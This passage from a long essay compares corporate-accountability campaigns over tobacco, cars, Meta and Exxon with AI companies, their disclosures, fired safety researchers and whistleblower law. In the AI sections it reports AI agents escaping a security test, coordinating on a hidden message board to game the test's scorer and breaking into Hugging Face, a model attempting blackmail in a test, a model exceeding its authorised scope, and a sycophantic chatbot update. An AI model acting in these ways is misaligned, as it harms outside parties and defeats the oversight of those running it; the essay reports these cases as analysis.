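Kaley's case was the closest to Cipollone's. She said she became addicted to the apps as a child and that they worsened her mental health. *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that her lawyers showed jurors an internal Meta document that read "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". But she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, when Instagram's minimum age was 13. Cipollone started smoking at 16, which jurors could more easily call a choice.

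Kaley's lawyers also had to get past Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, so they sued over design features such as autoplay and endless feeds rather than the posts themselves. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused Meta and Google's request for a new trial in June, and both have appealed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and the Associated Press' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* (2026). The appeals court could still decide that design and content are harder to separate than the jury assumed.

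Meta relied on the unsettled-science account. Its lawyers argued that the states' claims failed because the standard psychiatric manual, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, has no diagnosis of social media addiction (Los Angeles Times, *Is social media addiction real?*, 2026). Meta was right about the manual, and researchers do disagree about how much harm social media does. But the court refused to throw out the states' case before trial, and by the time that trial opened, two juries had found against the company.

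In New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He compared them to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its walls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). But he held that Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering changes to Meta's algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay. He also held that a 1998 children's privacy law prevented him from requiring stricter age checks, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

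Less than three weeks later, Meta accepted several restrictions of this kind in its settlement with the other states. The terms, listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), include a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 that only a parent can lift, better detection of underage users, a feed option without personalised recommendations, and an independent auditor who can report to the attorneys general. A company can agree to restrictions that a judge may have no power to order, so critics can gain from a trial even when the law limits what they could win in a ruling.

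Why Meta settled is less clear. In *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026), James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the trial evidence and a pending California bill. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, had testified that young users had harmful experiences much more often than the company publicly admitted. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had just taken the stand, and Mark Zuckerberg was due to follow. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out that such settlements keep executives from testifying and internal documents from becoming public. But the states were also asking for up to $1.4 trillion, and any company might pay $17 billion to avoid even a small risk of having to pay that.

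The payments are large for a consumer case but small for Meta. Spread evenly over ten years, the $17 billion comes to $1.7 billion a year, less than 3% of Meta's 2025 profit, which the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts at about $60 billion. Of the total, $5 billion depends on Snap, TikTok and YouTube reaching similar deals, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. Florida's attorney general, who did not join the settlement, called the payouts "peanuts", according to Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) quotes Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, who thought some of the product changes would have been hard to get through legislation. Meta denied the allegations.

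It is unclear how much of this was due to Haugen. Her documents prompted the states' investigation, or at least came just before it. But by 2026 the states had former employees as witnesses and documents obtained in discovery, and the largest penalty came in a case with no obvious connection to her leak.

That case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair of 2018. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Judge Francis Mathew listed 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years and found that Facebook kept making privacy promises after its own employees had warned that it could not keep them. Meta's lawyer objected that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. International Business Times' *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico* reports that the jury also rejected some of the state's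 claims, including one about COVID-19 misinformation.

A case with no identified victim produced a penalty more than 4,000 times the size of Kaley's award against the two companies. New Mexico's law sets a penalty for each violation, and Mathew chose roughly $570 for each of 43.9 million violations. Critics with a weak injury case but strong evidence that a company made false statements are probably better off with a law like that than with an injury claim. The penalty may not survive an appeal, since Meta argues that it breaches constitutional limits on fines.

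More than 3,000 individual cases and 1,300 school-district complaints were pending against the social media companies when the Oakland trial began, according to The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US* (2026). The companies agreed to pay a combined $27 million to settle the first school case due for trial, brought by a rural Kentucky district. In Los Angeles, the young plaintiffs next due for trial either settled or dropped their claims. One settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and then withdrew the claims against Meta, so Meta avoided a trial without settling, according to The Straits Times. Kaley's is therefore the only individual case there to have reached a verdict.

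### General Motors and the fuel-fire memo

Edward Ivey's 1973 estimate that burn deaths cost General Motors about $2.40 a car matches what critics believed about the Pinto memo more closely than the memo itself does. Ivey counted GM's own cars and calculated a cost for each. He also warned that it was impossible to put a value on human life, but critics seldom quote this warning.

The $4.9 billion verdict in 1999 followed a crash on Christmas Eve 1993, when a drunk driver hit Patricia Anderson's Chevrolet Malibu from behind in Los Angeles. The car caught fire, and Anderson, her four children and a friend were badly burned. Her lawyers said GM could have made the fuel tank safer for $8.59 a car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion, still some ten times the compensation. GM appealed, and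 the two sides later settled for an undisclosed sum.

GM complained that the judge had kept the jurors from hearing that the other driver was drunk. If they had heard it, they might have put more of the blame on him. But an obvious second culprit doesn't necessarily clear the company. In 1998 a Florida jury considered a crash in which a loose trailer pierced the fuel tank of a GM station wagon and killed a boy, Shane McGee. The jurors knew about the trailer, and they found both its driver and GM at fault. They awarded $60 million after seeing internal documents about a metal shield that would have cost $4.50 a car.

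Neither verdict led to a recall. Jurors could punish GM for these cars but could not make it fix the others on the road.

### The pickup trucks and *Dateline*

In the 1990s the Center for Auto Safety came close to repeating its Pinto campaign. From 1973 to 1987 GM had sold full-size pickup trucks with the fuel tanks mounted outside the frame, where a car hitting the side could crush them. In August 1992 the Center petitioned NHTSA, the car-safety regulator, for a recall. The campaign had a blameless victim, Shannon Moseley, a 17-year-old who had burned to death in one of the trucks in 1989. It also had an insider, Ronald Elwell, a GM engineer who had spent years helping the company defend its fuel systems and now testified against it. GM got a court order barring him from testifying in other people's suits, but in 1998 the US Supreme Court held that the order did not bind a court in another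 state.

On 17 November 1992 NBC's *Dateline* showed a car hitting one of the trucks, which burst into flames. NBC did not tell viewers that the testers had fixed small rocket motors under the truck to make sure that leaking petrol would ignite. GM's investigators found the wrecked trucks in a scrapyard. On 4 February 1993 an Atlanta jury awarded Moseley's parents $105 million. Four days later GM held a press conference on the rigged test and sued NBC, which apologised on air the next evening. The president of NBC News resigned within weeks.

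Criminologists have compared how the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* covered the dangerous trucks and the rigged test during the same months. NBC's misconduct was much easier to report because it had happened once, on film, and NBC admitted it, while engineers disagreed about the trucks and GM admitted nothing. The rocket motors had no bearing on whether the tanks were safe, but GM could now point to a proven fraud whenever anyone questioned their safety.

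*Dateline* probably hurt the critics more in the news than at the regulator. In April 1993, two months after the apology, NHTSA asked GM to recall the trucks voluntarily, and GM refused. In October 1994 the Transportation Secretary, Federico Peña, announced an initial finding that the trucks were defective, and said about 150 people had died in fires after crashes they would otherwise have survived. GM went to court and argued that the trucks met the federal standard. In December the government dropped the matter in return for GM spending about $51 million on safety programmes. An appeals court had already overturned the Moseley verdict because of how the family's lawyers had argued the case.

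### What Exxon knew

Exxon's papers on climate change are at least as strong evidence of what the company knew as the tobacco companies' papers are. In July 1977 James Black, a senior company scientist, told Exxon's top managers that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. *InsideClimate News* and the *Los Angeles Times* published this and much else in 2015.

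In "Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications" (2017), Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes then compared what the company had told different audiences. About 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers that took a position acknowledged that climate change is real and that people are causing it. Only 12% of the company's newspaper advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. In 2023, Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes reported in *Science* that 63% to 83% of the company scientists' global warming forecasts had proved accurate.

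ExxonMobil replied that critics had picked out a few statements, and that its scientists had published their work openly. The second point is true, and it is a better defense than Philip Morris could have given for research it ran through its lawyers. But it does not explain why ExxonMobil made different claims in its advertorials than its scientists made in their papers.

The evidence has produced headlines and many lawsuits but no comparable settlement. New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil, alleging that it had misled investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules, and lost at trial in December 2019. The judge said his decision did not absolve ExxonMobil of contributing to climate change. The case was about accounting, so Black's 1977 warning had almost no bearing on it. The Alaskan village of Kivalina had earlier sued ExxonMobil and other energy companies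 over coastal erosion, but a federal judge dismissed that case in 2009, partly because nobody could trace the village's losses to the companies' emissions. The top courts of Hawaii and Colorado have since let local governments sue under state law, but none of those suits had reached a jury by the end of 2025.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Documents | Insider | Victims | Reporting | Main obstacle | Furthest point reached |
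|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto, 1974–80 | Crash tests, memo | Harley Copp | A burned boy, three girls | Strong | Standard of proof in the criminal trial | Recall and civil damages |
| Cipollone, 1988 | Some | None | A smoker | Little | Her own choice, New Jersey's rule on blame | Small award, overturned |
| State tobacco suits, 1994–98 | Millions of pages | Williams, Wigand | Taxpayers, children | Strong | Congress | Payments, limits on marketing |
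| GM cars, 1998–99 | Ivey memo, cost of fixes | Former engineers | Burned children | Mostly after the verdicts | Other drivers at fault | Verdicts, no recall |
| GM pickups, 1992–94 | Yes | Elwell | A teenager | Discredited | Trucks met the standard, GM sued | Initial finding of a defect |
| Facebook, 2021–26 | Slides, then discovery | Haugen, Béjar | Children | Strong | Free speech, Section 230 | Verdicts under appeal, settlement, product changes |
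| Exxon, 2015–25 | Strong | Retired scientists | Places more than people | Strong | Tracing the harm | News coverage, suits in progress |

All but one of the campaigns in the table had documents, an insider and some press coverage, so those three resources can't explain why the results differ so much. Critics may still need them, but the table can't be used to check, because campaigns without documents rarely become famous enough to study and it includes almost none. The victims vary more, and the two cases with the least sympathetic or least identifiable victims, Cipollone and Exxon, did worst. But New Mexico's $25 billion judgment shows that a plaintiff can win without a victim if the law punishes the lie itself.

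### Weighing the rival explanations

Settled science helps critics less than one might expect. The link between smoking and lung cancer had been official for 24 years when the Newark jury blamed Cipollone, and the main facts of climate change are as well established as anything in these cases. Meta lost while the science was still in dispute. A state that sues over false statements doesn't have to prove how much harm the product did, so an unsettled question can hurt a company that promised there was nothing to worry about.

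A regulator with the power to act was important in the Pinto recall, and the FDA's tobacco rules failed because it lacked authority. But NHTSA had the same power over GM's pickups and settled for $51 million. Ford gave in days before a public hearing, while GM sued. NHTSA also had a weaker case against GM, because the trucks had passed the federal test and it could not point to a part already standard on the newer model, as it had with the Pinto's plastic shield. GM's redesigned trucks had the tank inside the frame, but moving the tank on millions of old trucks would have been a much bigger job than adding a shield. Two cases are too few to tell whether the cost of the remedy, GM's willingness to fight or the *Dateline* scandal made the difference.

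Whether a cheap remedy exists seems to affect what critics get. When one existed, they could ask for a repair. Tobacco companies had no safe cigarette to switch to, so the states got money and limits on marketing. Exxon's critics have the hardest task, since the only real remedy is to sell less of the product. Facebook falls somewhere in between, because a time limit is easy to program but reduces the attention the company gets from users. Meta accepted lower limits only on the condition that its rivals did too.

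Political climate explains the failures in Congress better than the results in court. McCain's bill failed when the documents had just become public. GM's pickup settlement came less than a month after Republicans, who were less friendly to regulation, won control of Congress, though nobody has shown that the election caused the settlement. Attorneys general from both parties sued Meta, while members of Congress from both parties agreed about the harm but could not agree on a law. An attorney general can succeed through a judge's ruling or a settlement, whereas a single senator's objection at a critical moment can stop a bill.

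The best-supported explanation for the different outcomes is that critics did better when a well-funded plaintiff sued under a law where liability did not depend on the victim's choices. This fits the change in tobacco cases after 1994 and the gap between Kaley's award and the states' settlement. These conditions are not enough on their own, since New York had money and a law that looked suitable when it lost to ExxonMobil.

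Money and documents are the hardest factors to separate, because money pays for the litigation that produces documents. Minnesota got 35 million pages from the tobacco companies by outlasting their lawyers, and the states that sued Meta could spend almost three years preparing for trial. Haugen's leak is the closest case to documents without money. Within weeks it led to Senate hearings and a pause in work on an unreleased product. The payments and the enforceable limits on Instagram came almost five years later, after the states had taken Meta to trial.

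## AI companies' documents and insiders

Advocates can show without a lawsuit that the people who build advanced AI think it may be dangerous, whereas smokers' lawyers spent about forty years trying to prove that cigarette makers privately believed what they publicly denied. In May 2023 the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Developers also publish system cards, which describe what a new model can do, how the company tested it and what risks it found. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 that the model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in 84% of the runs of one test.

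Some of these disclosures would have caused a scandal if they had been leaked. In October 2025 OpenAI said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that is around 1.2 million people. OpenAI published the figure in a post about making ChatGPT safer and did not indicate whether the chatbot had caused anyone's distress.

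AI safety advocates therefore have plenty of evidence that developers know about dangers, but much less evidence of what managers chose to do about them.

### What OpenAI put on record about Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as AI agents, programs that can work through long tasks on their own. The agents got out of the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July.

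On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account. The same day METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page one. OpenAI gave these dates in its report:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to exchange notes with other agents, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
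- 27 June: a security tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to agents in a test and advised that the test need not stop.
- 5 July: staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server, and shut it down. The tests resumed two days later.
- 11–13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 19–20 July: another alarm led OpenAI to its own agents.

A plaintiff's lawyer could use such a list. Staff received an alarm two weeks before the break-in, found its cause and let the test continue. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But its account is what Deborah Stone would call an inadvertent story, with some mechanical parts. OpenAI said the leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

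OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood work at its offices for six days in total, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators could tell this from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them, because models of this type write out their reasoning as they work. Tobacco lawyers never had internal records like these. The models produced them automatically, so nobody worried about how they would look in court. A company can still delete such transcripts, or build models that write down less.

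OpenAI also chose what the outsiders could examine, asking them to look only at 7–13 July, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The decision of 27 June fell outside that week, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the reasons for it. Forlini also found that OpenAI had left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations, which it thinks could take weeks or months, to trace such behaviour to its causes, including the training.

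### What openness does for each side

A company that publishes its own bad news leaves critics less to expose and gets to choose the words. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which makes one firm's failure sound like news about the whole field. Admitting a mistake early also tends to work when the fault looks like incompetence, as Kim's experiments with the job applicant suggest, and OpenAI's timeline reads like an admission of that kind of fault.

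Disclosure could also help companies argue that the public knew the risks. A developer might tell a jury that its system cards had warned users, much as tobacco companies pointed to the warnings on cigarette packs. That argument would be weak against Hugging Face, which was not taking part in OpenAI's test and had not accepted any risk.

However, a published admission saves critics much legal work. OpenAI's timeline works rather like the indexes that Minnesota's lawyers had to fight the tobacco companies to get, because investigators can now ask for the 27 June alarm, the names of the staff who answered it and their messages to each other. About two days before the reports came out, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena about the incident, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

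Companies also decide when to disclose incidents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, complains that OpenAI has tended to disclose after outsiders had found something. They mention incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites, and claim that OpenAI kept at least one quiet for weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked". The three writers help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. Their complaint fits the Hugging Face case only partly, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until four days after Hugging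 Face went public.

AI companies' openness probably hurts critics most in the news, because a secret is more newsworthy than an admission. It probably helps them most with courts and regulators, who care about what a company knew on a particular date.

### Documents that come closer to a choice

An AI company's internal document would have to reveal something missing from its system cards to be as damaging as the tobacco papers. It could show managers overruling safety staff or skipping tests, or contain a private estimate of danger that contradicted the public one.

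On 29 September 2026 the *New York Times* reported on emails in which two OpenAI employees had warned top executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the story. In this account executives received a warning and gave a commercial reason for going ahead, whereas according to OpenAI's own report its leaders had not understood the warning signs. But the *Times* described the emails without publishing them in full, and nothing reported so far indicates that they mentioned the message board.

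In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico had filed in its child-safety suit against the company. In the messages, from early 2024, Meta's child-safety staff objected to chatbots that would play romantic roles as minors and pushed for controls that would let parents switch the chatbots off. One employee wrote that managers of the AI division had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. Meta said the state had picked the messages selectively.

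OpenAI has admitted to overriding its testers. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. It then explained that some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because users in trials liked it, a decision it described as "the wrong call". The explanation gives critics a very clear example of a company putting popularity ahead of its own experts. But the harm looked small at the time, and the company had already fixed it.

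The evidence on skipped tests comes mostly from people's memories. Staff told the *Washington Post* in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch was stressful. Families suing OpenAI over suicides now use the staff's account. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the approval of a joint safety board. Microsoft disputed this at first and later confirmed it.

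No private estimate that contradicts a public one has come out. The nearest evidence concerns Altman's general candour. Helen Toner, who helped remove him as chief executive for a few days in 2023, said he had given OpenAI's board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". But the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety did not cause it.

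The most damaging AI document so far is Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, parts of which Reuters published in August 2025. The company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which ran to more than 200 pages and allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called such examples erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation within days.

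Meta had written down what its chatbots were allowed to do, in terms any parent could understand, whereas critics of Ford had to infer the company's choice from an unprotected fuel tank. The rules don't prove that a chatbot harmed a particular child, but most readers would have condemned them anyway.

| A document would show | Closest so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Managers overruled safety staff | Emails at OpenAI, messages at Meta | Full texts, and a link from the advice to a later harm |
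| Managers skipped or rushed tests | Staff accounts of GPT-4o and the trial in India | Dated company records |
| A private estimate contradicted a public one | None on safety | The estimate |
| Managers approved a harmful practice | Meta's chatbot rules | A child who was harmed as a result |

The case of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is more ambiguous. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do. On its face this is to OpenAI's credit, since the company ran the tests and held the model back because of the result. But the company now has that result in its files. If it later releases a model with the same fault, critics will be able to say that it knew, and since when.

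Lawyers have already used AI companies' internal records to win large sums over copyright. Authors who sued Anthropic learned in discovery that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Copyright law sets damages for each work, so the authors did not have to prove their individual losses. New Mexico's privacy suit against Meta over Cambridge Analytica, which was separate from its child-safety suit, also led to a penalty for each violation, but nobody has an equivalent claim over a badly monitored test.

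### Warnings and evidence

Newspapers tend to call an insider a whistleblower whether she tells the public what she fears or what she saw, but outsiders can check only what she saw.

OpenAI backed down fastest when the evidence was about its contracts. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents he had signed, which gave OpenAI the power to take the shares back. Within about a week OpenAI had dropped the terms and released former staff from their promises. Altman's public statement did not match the company's private records, though the mismatch was not about the danger of AI.

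Kokotajlo had refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop punishing criticism, to set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns to boards and regulators, and to tolerate public disclosure when those channels failed. The signers described risks in general terms and revealed almost nothing about particular models, partly because, as they complained in the letter, their contracts stopped them.

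William Saunders, another signer, gave more specific evidence when he testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. He said that for long periods at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models. Anyone with the right records could confirm or refute that. Two years later, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described similar weaknesses, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. They said staff had warned top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The story appeared after federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its programme was working.

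Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares had vested, and warned publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. His warning spread far beyond the industry. But Anthropic's leaders had often expressed the same belief, and neither the company nor its critics could check the prediction.

Warnings and evidence seem to work better together. Coxon's warning came days after the METR report, which had shaken him, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story republished by Hindustan Times. His resignation alone could have looked like one man's fears, but reporters could also point to the report and describe something that had just happened.

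### When the company agrees

In July 2026 more than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. After Coxon resigned, Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, again backed the idea of pacing.

No cigarette maker endorsed the Surgeon General's report on smoking in 1964. A company that endorses such a warning can no longer claim the science is unsettled, and officials will find it hard to dismiss the critics as cranks. But the critics also lose their best accusation, that the company knew of the harm and denied it. The argument then moves to the remedy, where Facebook's critics stalled in Congress.

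A company can also endorse a remedy while changing little about its own conduct if the remedy depends on everyone else. For example, a developer can sincerely support a joint slowdown but continue at full speed because its rivals and other countries have not agreed to one. Meta accepted lower limits for teenagers on a similar condition, but a group of attorneys general had written that condition into an enforceable settlement.

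A company's public promises give critics something to compare with its conduct. On 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. On 29 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, at least one of them over his dealings with an outside evaluator. Koch and his co-authors centred their article on this sequence.

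They also point out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he wanted to prevent a race towards AI that people cannot monitor, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI itself published that the model is harder to monitor than earlier ones. Both statements were public, so the comparison required no leak. It only makes OpenAI look inconsistent, though, and most people have forgiven companies for more serious faults.

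### The October dismissals

The three researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been trying to get companies to promise to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email and says she reported the mistake at once.

OpenAI suspected that someone had leaked details of its model designs, and security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni and Korbak say that managers cited disappearing messages on Signal as a reason for dismissing them. The company said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*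 quotes the statement at length. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the three say they never received a written explanation.

OpenAI also agreed with most of what the researchers asked for in an open letter, including outside assessors and readable reasoning, whereas Brown and Williamson never said that Wigand's criticisms had merit. OpenAI could therefore present the dispute as a personnel matter between people who shared the same goals.

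Campaigners instead described the three researchers as whistleblowers, as in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026). The word doesn't fit either side's account very well, because a whistleblower discloses evidence of wrongdoing or danger, and nobody claims that these three did. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders. OpenAI accuses them of mishandling secrets, and the leak it was investigating concerned the design of its models.

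The dismissals' effect on other staff may matter more. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. Balesni worries that OpenAI will use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The week after the dismissals became public, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Anthropic meanwhile gave METR staff "employee-like access", though not to the designs of its models.

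OpenAI had already fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024, after he sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI said he had leaked information and denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers to get their comments, after removing anything sensitive. In both cases the alleged offence was talking to outside safety researchers, which is part of a safety researcher's job.

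### What the law protects

Three sets of rules matter most, and they differ in whom they cover, what they let an insider report and who may hear it.

| | Who | What they can report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks | Specific danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | In force since January 2026 |
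| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former staff, contractors | Substantial and specific danger, security weaknesses, breaches of federal law | Federal officials, Congress, managers | Still a bill in November 2026 |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Staff, contractors, former staff, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Managers, regulators, in some cases the press | Cover AI Act breaches since August 2026 |

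SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An employee who reports such a risk needs only reasonable cause to believe it exists, but the threshold still excludes most harms people have actually suffered from AI. The list of protected staff is also short, which *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes to late amendments. An engineer who works on advertising and finds a suppressed test result would have to rely on California's general law, which protects people who report illegal conduct.

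Another provision of SB 53 may prove more useful to critics because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An internal estimate that contradicted a system card would be natural evidence of a breach, and a safety employee who took it to the attorney general would have legal protection. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. No court has yet decided how to count violations under SB 53, and New Mexico's privacy judgment against Meta was so large because of the number of violations counted.

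The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect someone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not the danger is illegal. Sayidali and colleagues think this is the right test because AI staff often worry about things that no law yet forbids, and federal employees have had similar protection for decades. They campaign for such laws, but the gap in protection they describe is real. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to waive these rights. In late September Grassley tried to pass it without a vote and failed, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

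European law goes furthest in protecting insiders who talk to the press. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, a person can go to the press if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not acted, usually within three months, or if she has good reason to fear imminent danger to the public. She is then generally not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. SB 53 does not protect people who talk to reporters, and the federal bill would not either. But European courts would have trouble helping an engineer fired in San Francisco, where much of the industry is based.

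In California, the emails that the two OpenAI employees sent executives about monitoring would count as protected reports if the two worked on safety risks and reasonably believed that a catastrophe was possible. Their conversations with the *Times* would not be protected. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect messages to Redwood or METR, although those organisations are the outsiders best able to judge a technical warning.

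### Shares, contracts and help

A protected employee can still lose a lot of money. Kokotajlo has said that the shares he risked made up about 85% of his family's wealth. AI staff now have more to lose, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning to sell shares to the public at very high valuations. Unlike the law on health care fraud, none of the three sets of rules offers a reward to offset the loss.

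A stock market listing could also help whistleblowers. A listed company has to describe its risks to investors, so staff could complain to the SEC that it had misled investors, as Haugen's lawyers did over Facebook. In 2024, former OpenAI staff made a narrower complaint to the SEC, that the company's agreements discouraged employees from reporting to regulators.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she opposed a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can tell who is right.

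Several groups besides Whistleblower Aid, which represented Haugen, now help insiders before they go public. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, passes anonymous questions to outside experts, so an employee can find out whether her worry makes sense without revealing company secrets. Psst, which Scorah co-founded, lets people store information in an encrypted safe and can connect those with similar concerns, so they are less likely to have to come forward alone. Neither group can protect an insider's job.

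Congress may itself soon ask AI companies for their documents. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and have promised to investigate technology companies, and Senator Edward Markey has suggested that they will issue many subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists how AI companies disclose safety incidents among the likely subjects. A subpoena would also help insiders. An engineer who volunteers a company's test results may be breaking her contract, but a private contract generally does not excuse her from testifying if a committee orders her to.

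## AI's victims, reporters and official allies

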